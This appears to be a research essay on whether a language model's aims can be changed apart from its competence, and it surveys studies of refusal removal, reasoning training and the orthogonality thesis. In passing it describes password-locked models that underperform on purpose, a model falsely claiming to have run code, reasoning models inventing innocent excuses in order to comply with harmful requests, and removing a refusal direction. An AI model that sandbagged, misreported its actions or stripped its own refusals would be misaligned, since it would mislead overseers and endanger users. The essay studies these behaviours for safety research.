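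The two studies used different models, requests and standards of harm. Yong and Bach also had each model reason for 500 tokens before answering, which let it justify complying, in many cases by inventing an innocent explanation, such as that the user might be writing a story. They cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models become much safer when made to answer without thinking. Running both groups of models through both sets of tests would help show why the results differ.

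The trained models could still recognise harm, and they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the requests were safe. But as one model, s1.1-7B, wrote an innocent explanation, its internal signal of harmfulness weakened and its signal of compliance strengthened. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal again, the model refused more often. After reasoning training, the model could therefore still judge a request correctly when asked, but in practice it often reasoned to a different judgement.

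A few safety examples were enough to repair the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model on the same thousand reasoning examples plus as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The new version refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as the version trained without the safety examples. So reasoning training doesn't have to change what a model refuses, though it often does.

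These three models come close to filling three cells of the two-by-two table. The starting model refuses, the ordinary s1.1-7B reasons at length but seldom refuses, and the repaired version reasons at length and refuses. The fourth cell would hold a model that seldom refuses and reasons only as well as the starting model. Removing the refusal direction from the starting model might produce one, if the result for earlier chat models holds up on harder tests.

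### Why harmless training has side effects

The theory that Springer and colleagues offer describes how fine-tuning on harmless data could gradually erode safety. For simplicity, they assume that the original model already responds ideally, so any departure from its responses is a loss. After a small change Δθ to the weights, the loss is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's responses react to a change in each direction. The loss therefore grows with the square of the distance moved along a sensitive direction.

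The theory then requires that only a few directions are sensitive, that training starts out almost at right angles to them, and that its path later curves towards them. If the path curves steadily, its sideways drift grows with the square of training time. Since the loss grows with the square of the drift, it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At exactly that rate, a loss of 0.01 after ten steps would become 0.16 after 20 and 0.81 after 30, so safety could seem intact for a while and then appear to collapse.

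This fourth-power law holds only early in training, before effects that the calculation leaves out become important. The conclusion also assumes, without proof, that the path curves towards sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this curvature because it would take too much computing power, but they confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. When fine-tuning could change every weight, models whose weights had moved further along those directions tended to be more harmful, but the relationship was unclear with adapters.

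Springer and colleagues' experiments show that side effects depend heavily on the model. They fine-tuned two models on 100 GSM8K problems and had a judging model rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. When all weights were trained, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. With adapters, Qwen's score reached 3.63 and Llama's stayed at 1.10. Springer and colleagues call the degradation unavoidable, but it did not occur in the Llama model with an adapter.

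Awasthi and colleagues explain a more direct side effect, which they call fine-tuning spillover. Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. We want to raise its output by 2 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary training finds the smallest change that works, which is to add 1 to each weight. This has the unintended effect of raising the output for (1, 0) by 1. Adding 2 to only the second weight would have made the same correction without changing the output for (1, 0).

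In this example, only the smaller change spills over. Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that a small change can spill over. The spillover depends on the overlap between the directions in weight space that affect the training examples and those that affect other inputs. If the overlap is at least γ, the average squared change on other inputs is at least proportional to γ² times the squared change on the training examples. Keeping the weights close to their original values is therefore not enough to prevent spillover.

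The proof covers training on a few examples with squared error, and assumes the weights move so little that the model responds almost linearly. The researchers tested it on linear models and simple non-linear ones, not on large language models. Spillover in the theorem means any change in output, whether it affects an aim, an ability or only the wording.

Both theories give reasons to expect side effects from ordinary training, but neither implies that every possible change must have them. Both are therefore compatible with a model's goals being separate from its competence. They also apply to any two skills, and could equally explain why training on algebra damaged a model's French.

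### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment could settle the question by trying to fill all four cells of the two-by-two table with versions of one model, then repeating the attempt in several model families. Springer and colleagues' results for Qwen and Llama show why one family isn't enough. To guard against pairs of changes that work only by chance, the researchers should choose their two changes using one set of training runs and report the results from new runs.

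The two changes also need to be matched, for example by using adapters of the same size, the same number of examples and the same training method. A third change of equal size, aimed at something unrelated such as the model's use of punctuation, would show how much damage any change of that size does. Researchers comparing two ways of training reasoning should also match the amount of improvement. Cho and colleagues' comparison would have been fairer if they had stopped the supervised training once it had improved performance in mathematics as much as RLVR did.

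Tests of competence must be hard enough that scores can rise or fall, and long enough to detect a modest loss. For a model that solves about half the problems, a 30-problem test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,500 problems. Researchers should decide in advance how small a difference counts as no change, since a short test can easily miss a real difference. They should report unfinished answers separately and try several prompts, in case the model has an ability that some prompts don't bring out.

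Measuring the aim is harder. As with the mouse in the maze, researchers would have to vary the situation by changing the subject, language and length of the conversation, giving the model tasks that involve tools, and sometimes blocking the obvious route. But finding another route takes competence, so a model that gives up may lack the aim, or it may have the aim and not know what else to try. These tests can therefore compare aims fairly only between models that are equally good at getting around obstacles.

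## Is bringing out an ability itself a change of aim?

The symmetry objection assumes that a small change can improve a model's reasoning without altering its aims. A defender of the argument from small changes can deny this. Perhaps the change only altered what the model tries to do, so that it now checks its work and keeps going until it has an answer, without giving it any new ability. If small changes always work this way, they are a sign of a changed aim even when they raise the model's mathematics score.

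The reply has some support, since Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows. Whether that amounts to a change of aim depends on whether knowing when to use a skill is part of competence.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew the standard distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" follows the rules of English, but most people need a moment to work out that the students recognised the boy and the boy pointed out the man. Chomsky attributes such difficulties to factors such as limited memory, which are not part of a speaker's grammar.

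His list of conditions that affect performance alone includes memory limits, distractions and slips, which are not aims. A change can therefore improve performance without adding to competence or altering any aim. The list also includes "shifts of attention and interest", which seems to help the defender, because an interest is something like an aim, and a speaker who loses interest halfway through a sentence hasn't forgotten any grammar.

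Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models. They define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and collect cases of failure despite competence. An animal may ignore a mark it can see on itself in a mirror because it doesn't want to remove it, so that failure comes from its aims. But a student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it at once with pen and paper, though she wanted the answer just as much before. A bilingual child may stumble over a word because the equivalent in the other language interferes.

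Language models have counterparts to the pen and paper and to the interfering word. One experimental model can repeat its internal computation many times before it writes anything. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights and task stayed the same. In other experiments, small networks had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still made mistakes because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. A small change that suppressed the memorised answers would raise such a network's score, and we would not need to say that its aim had changed.

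The 13-number adapter could raise a model's score by giving it more written working to build on or by suppressing a bad habit. The defender therefore needs evidence that the model is trying to do something new, as well as a better score.

### Is knowing when part of knowing how?

Even if training only changes when a model uses its skills, that may still be a change in competence. A chess beginner can make every move that a grandmaster makes, and they differ only in which moves they choose and when. If timing were not part of competence, the two would be equally competent. Language models are an extreme case, because any of them can write any token, and their ability is in writing the right one at the right point. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, instead of where the trained model would have put it, accuracy fell by more than half.

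A determined defender could still say that whenever a small change improves a model's performance, it does so by changing the model's aim. The claim that small changes act only on aims would then be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

Other definitions lead to the opposite answer before any experiment is run. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance in how it behaves when prompted. Any adapter that has an effect changes some of those probabilities. Read broadly, the definition would therefore count every such adapter as a change in competence, including one that only stops a model from refusing, and goal separability would fail by definition.

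A narrower, more useful reading counts only the probabilities that bear on a particular skill, such as whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". An adapter can easily change what the model refuses without changing which of those sentences is more probable.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looked for competence in the models' activations instead, and compared base models with their fine-tuned chat versions. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on language tests but did not significantly change the competence measured in their activations. This fits fairly well with the defender's view that a little training can bring out competence a model already has. The tests covered grammar and concepts, though, and the result may not hold for reasoning over many steps. Activations can also contain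 information that the model can't use.

Even if the defender is right about checking, the point doesn't extend to final goals. A student who learns to check her sums still wants to get them right or to pass the exam, as she did before. Checking is a new habit that serves that goal. It counts as an aim only in the weak sense that any disposition does, and if refusal is an aim only in that sense, small changes to refusal don't change final goals either.

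### Holding competence fixed

A simpler reply is to set aside the size of the change and argue only that a model's goals are separable from its competence. A change of any size could show this if it altered a goal and left competence intact.

That is correct, but accepting it means accepting the symmetry objection's conclusion. A refusal direction with a few thousand coordinates is then no better evidence that goals are separate from competence than a year of retraining would be, provided that both leave competence unchanged. The case for separability therefore depends on showing that competence is unchanged in both cases.

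Test scores alone can't settle this, because they measure performance rather than competence. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 problems and solves all 70. After a change, it can solve 80 but gives up on ten of them, so it still scores 70.

Part of the remedy is to give both versions of the model the same help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about sentences in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject across several nested clauses. People did better than language models in one study, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. An experimenter who has changed a model's aims should likewise search for the best prompt for each version, allow both the same amount of reasoning, and compare their best results.

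The answer format also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test about other people's false beliefs. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to different endings may show that it has the competence being tested.

A real decline in one skill can also look like a decline in another. Models can match people at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. If a change of aim damaged a model's counting, its score on these puzzles could fall even though it could still reason by analogy. The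 damage would still matter for goal separability, since counting is a competence too, but the experimenter would be wrong about which skill had declined.

Helping a model perform at its best can undo the change being studied. Even harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so a model that refuses dangerous requests may stop refusing them after extra training in mathematics. The experimenter therefore has to measure aims and competence in the same version of the model, after all such help has been given.

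### Opposite aims and a ceiling on ability

A defender might also suggest that small changes can shift a model's aims either way but can raise its ability only up to a limit. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse less by removing a direction and refuse more by adding it. Small changes to reasoning seem to lift a model only to the level that its earlier training made possible.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to define the ceiling. A problem is beyond a model if the model's chance of producing a correct solution is negligible, and feasible if that chance exceeds a fixed margin. Elicitation should be able to make the model reliably solve the problems in between, but should not help with those beyond it.

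Finding the ceiling in practice is harder, since failed attempts can't prove that an ability is missing. By the paper's calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% after 128 failures in a row. Training might well make such rare successes common.

Small changes can also lower ability. A one-line instruction to answer like a young child will lower most models' scores, and password-locked models perform like much weaker ones until they are given the password. The defender can reply that these models are still as competent and only perform worse. But by that standard, eliciting reasoning also improves only performance. Small changes can raise or lower performance at mathematics, just as they can raise or lower the rate of refusal.

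Aims still differ from abilities in that an aim can have an opposing aim, whereas the opposite of a skill is just the lack of it. For example, one diplomat might want a ceasefire while an equally able one wants the war to continue. But this difference follows from what the words mean, and it would exist even if changing an aim always took a complete retraining.

The reply also needs the model to be equally competent at both extremes, which is harder to show when the model refuses too much. Arditi and colleagues found steady test scores in models with the refusal direction removed. A model that refuses to discuss yoga will leave exam questions unanswered even if it knows the answers, so its competence is harder to check.

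The range of aims that a small change can reach may be limited. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters, a Qwen model became more likely to claim that it had run code, but it did not learn to lash out at users. Some limits hold even in principle. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay that defends the orthogonality thesis, grants that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be an idiot might start out brilliant but wouldn't stay that way. Such goals are few and peculiar, so excluding them barely weakens the thesis. The practical limits on the goals one trained model can acquire are probably much tighter.

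### The price of flexible goals

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that a system must give something up to be free to change goals. Millidge separates orthogonality in design, where someone could build a general intelligence for any given goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while running. The essay is about orthogonality at runtime, which is closer to the case of small changes to a trained model, since they redirect a system that already exists.

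In a town with 1,000 junctions, a driver who only ever goes to the airport can memorise one turn for each junction and never has to plan. To reach every junction from every other by memory alone, the driver would have to memorise about a million turns. A map with perhaps 2,000 roads covers all the destinations, but the driver has to work out a route before each trip.

Many AI systems resemble the airport driver. Reinforcement learning often trains a system to take good actions directly, without a separate planner, and what it learns for one reward may be useless for another. Developers accept this because planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computation, and because the system can ignore whatever is irrelevant to its reward. Millidge concludes that full orthogonality is one end of a trade-off, and that nobody should expect it by default or treat it as the ideal. *The orthogonality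 question is an engineering question* also leaves room for computation to matter, since it allows that a narrow goal might produce general intelligence with an enormous amount of computing power.

Language models seem to be more flexible than the airport driver, within limits. One reply to Millidge's essay suggests that a model trained on human text can pursue any goal that is plausible in that text, which includes most human goals. If so, the model got much of its flexibility from learning to predict many kinds of writer. This would explain why small changes redirect dispositions so easily. It is also a reason not to generalise too far, because long training on one kind of reward might make a model more like the airport driver. A small change could then give it a new aim without the skill to pursue it.

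The limits may be less restrictive than they sound, because a model could often pursue a strange goal by ordinary means. Hardly anyone wants to fill the world with paperclips, but a model with that goal would need steel, factories, money and persuasive emails, and human text covers all of these. A lack of flexibility should matter most when the goal and the means are both unfamiliar.

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, not how hard they are to build, so Millidge's argument doesn't refute it. The argument does limit what small changes can show about final goals. Outside fiction, human text contains no record of an agent far more capable than any person. If further training produced such an agent, its earlier dispositions might persist as its abilities grew, or the new abilities might bring new aims. Redirecting the refusals of a model that learned from human text doesn't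 show which would happen.

### What counts as a goal?

Other critics object to the thesis's terms. The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2024) considers the thesis trivial, false or confused, depending on the reading, in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, which introduces a recorded discussion with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. In Belrose's view, it is trivial as a claim about what is possible and false as a claim about how often particular goals and levels of intelligence will occur together. Belrose also thinks the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make it trivially true are bad.

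A forum post, *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, replies that even the weak thesis rules out a tempting mistake: building a superintelligence as fast as possible, expecting it to discover the meaning of life and act accordingly. According to the post, Yudkowsky once argued along these lines and later changed his mind. This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but the thesis still doesn't predict what goals an AI will have. As one commenter on the post points out, it is compatible with any probability of an AI having bad goals, from zero to one.

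The complaint about definitions also applies to experiments on small changes. If intelligence just means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, then choosing sensible goals can't be part of it, and the two are separate by definition before anyone trains a model. It is better to define competence as the best performance anyone can get from a model, because separability could then be false. It would be false if every change to the model's dispositions also lowered that performance.

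Belrose also argues that knowledge and skills are not neutral between values, and that some goals are harder to instil because suitable training data are scarce. A model that takes up fraud might keep its full score in mathematics but be bad at fraud because it never learned how to win a victim's trust. Its poor results wouldn't show that it lacked the aim. But anyone who says that the same competence serves two aims should measure how well the model achieves each of them, and the usual general exams don't do that.

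Commenters on the forum post point out that people commonly read the thesis as saying that an AI must have goals and that those goals must be stable. An agent could equally have goals that drift, or none. A disposition that a very slight change can reverse is a poor candidate for a final goal. Olmo's base model gave harmful answers to unsafe requests far more often after a change of punctuation, so it hardly had a settled aim about how to answer them. A reversal that follows a change to the model's weights is weaker evidence of instability, since even a firmly held goal might not survive such a change, just as a brain injury can alter a person's settled character.

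### Do aims come from the training that produced the competence?

One hypothesis discussed on alignment forums is that a model's aims come mostly from whichever part of training gave it its abilities. A salesman who learns his trade over ten years on commission and then takes a one-day ethics course may be able to recite the principles but still close sales with the habits he learned on commission. Similarly, fine-tuning a capable model to say that it is harmless might teach it little more than to say so.

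The hypothesis would explain why refusals are so easy to remove, since developers usually add them after a model has acquired most of its abilities. But it is too strong for dispositions in general. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice adds little or no ability but still changes how models answer unrelated questions. Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's conduct in fictional dilemmas by training it to advise people about their own dilemmas, which presumably didn't make it much more capable either. The hypothesis is more plausible for aims that guide long projects, where a model relies on methods it learned by completing such projects.

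The hypothesis's predictions also depend on which training produced the competence. After a short run of RLVR on mathematics, most of the competence still comes from pre-training, so the model's aims should come from human text, with little influence from the reinforcement learning. If a longer run builds abilities that the starting model lacked, the aims should increasingly reflect whatever earned a reward.

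Small reasoning changes often affect a model's aims, at least for refusal. Yong and Bach's reasoning models were trained on harmless subjects, yet they complied with most harmful requests. If such changes merely elicited ability, as the symmetry objection suggests, they should have left aims largely alone. Either the training did more than elicit ability, or dispositions can change without any new competence.

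It is also unclear what aims such rewards would teach. A model earns the same reward for fixing a hospital's software as for fixing a casino's, which mainly trains it to serve whatever goal the prompt supplies. Even a perfect grader of code doesn't favor or discourage attitudes that never affect the code, such as whether people should stay in control of AI systems. A model might also use its methods for an aim it acquired in some other way, as the salesman might use the skills he learned on commission if he went to work for a charity. Goal separability allows skills and aims to come from different sources in this way.

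The ethics course may instead have little effect because a classroom is so unlike a sale, and the same lessons would have lasted if the salesman had learned them in front of customers. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same lessons in honesty, set within long software projects. The first copy would learn to do the projects and only then receive the lessons, on projects of the same kind. The second would learn both together. The two copies should end up equally competent, and both would have trained in equally realistic situations.

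If honesty then carried over to new projects equally well in both copies, realism would be the better explanation, and developers could hope to correct a model's aims after it had become capable. If honesty carried over much better in the second copy, aims would be harder to change once a model was competent. A small late change might then alter a model's surface behaviour without changing its final goal, if it had one.
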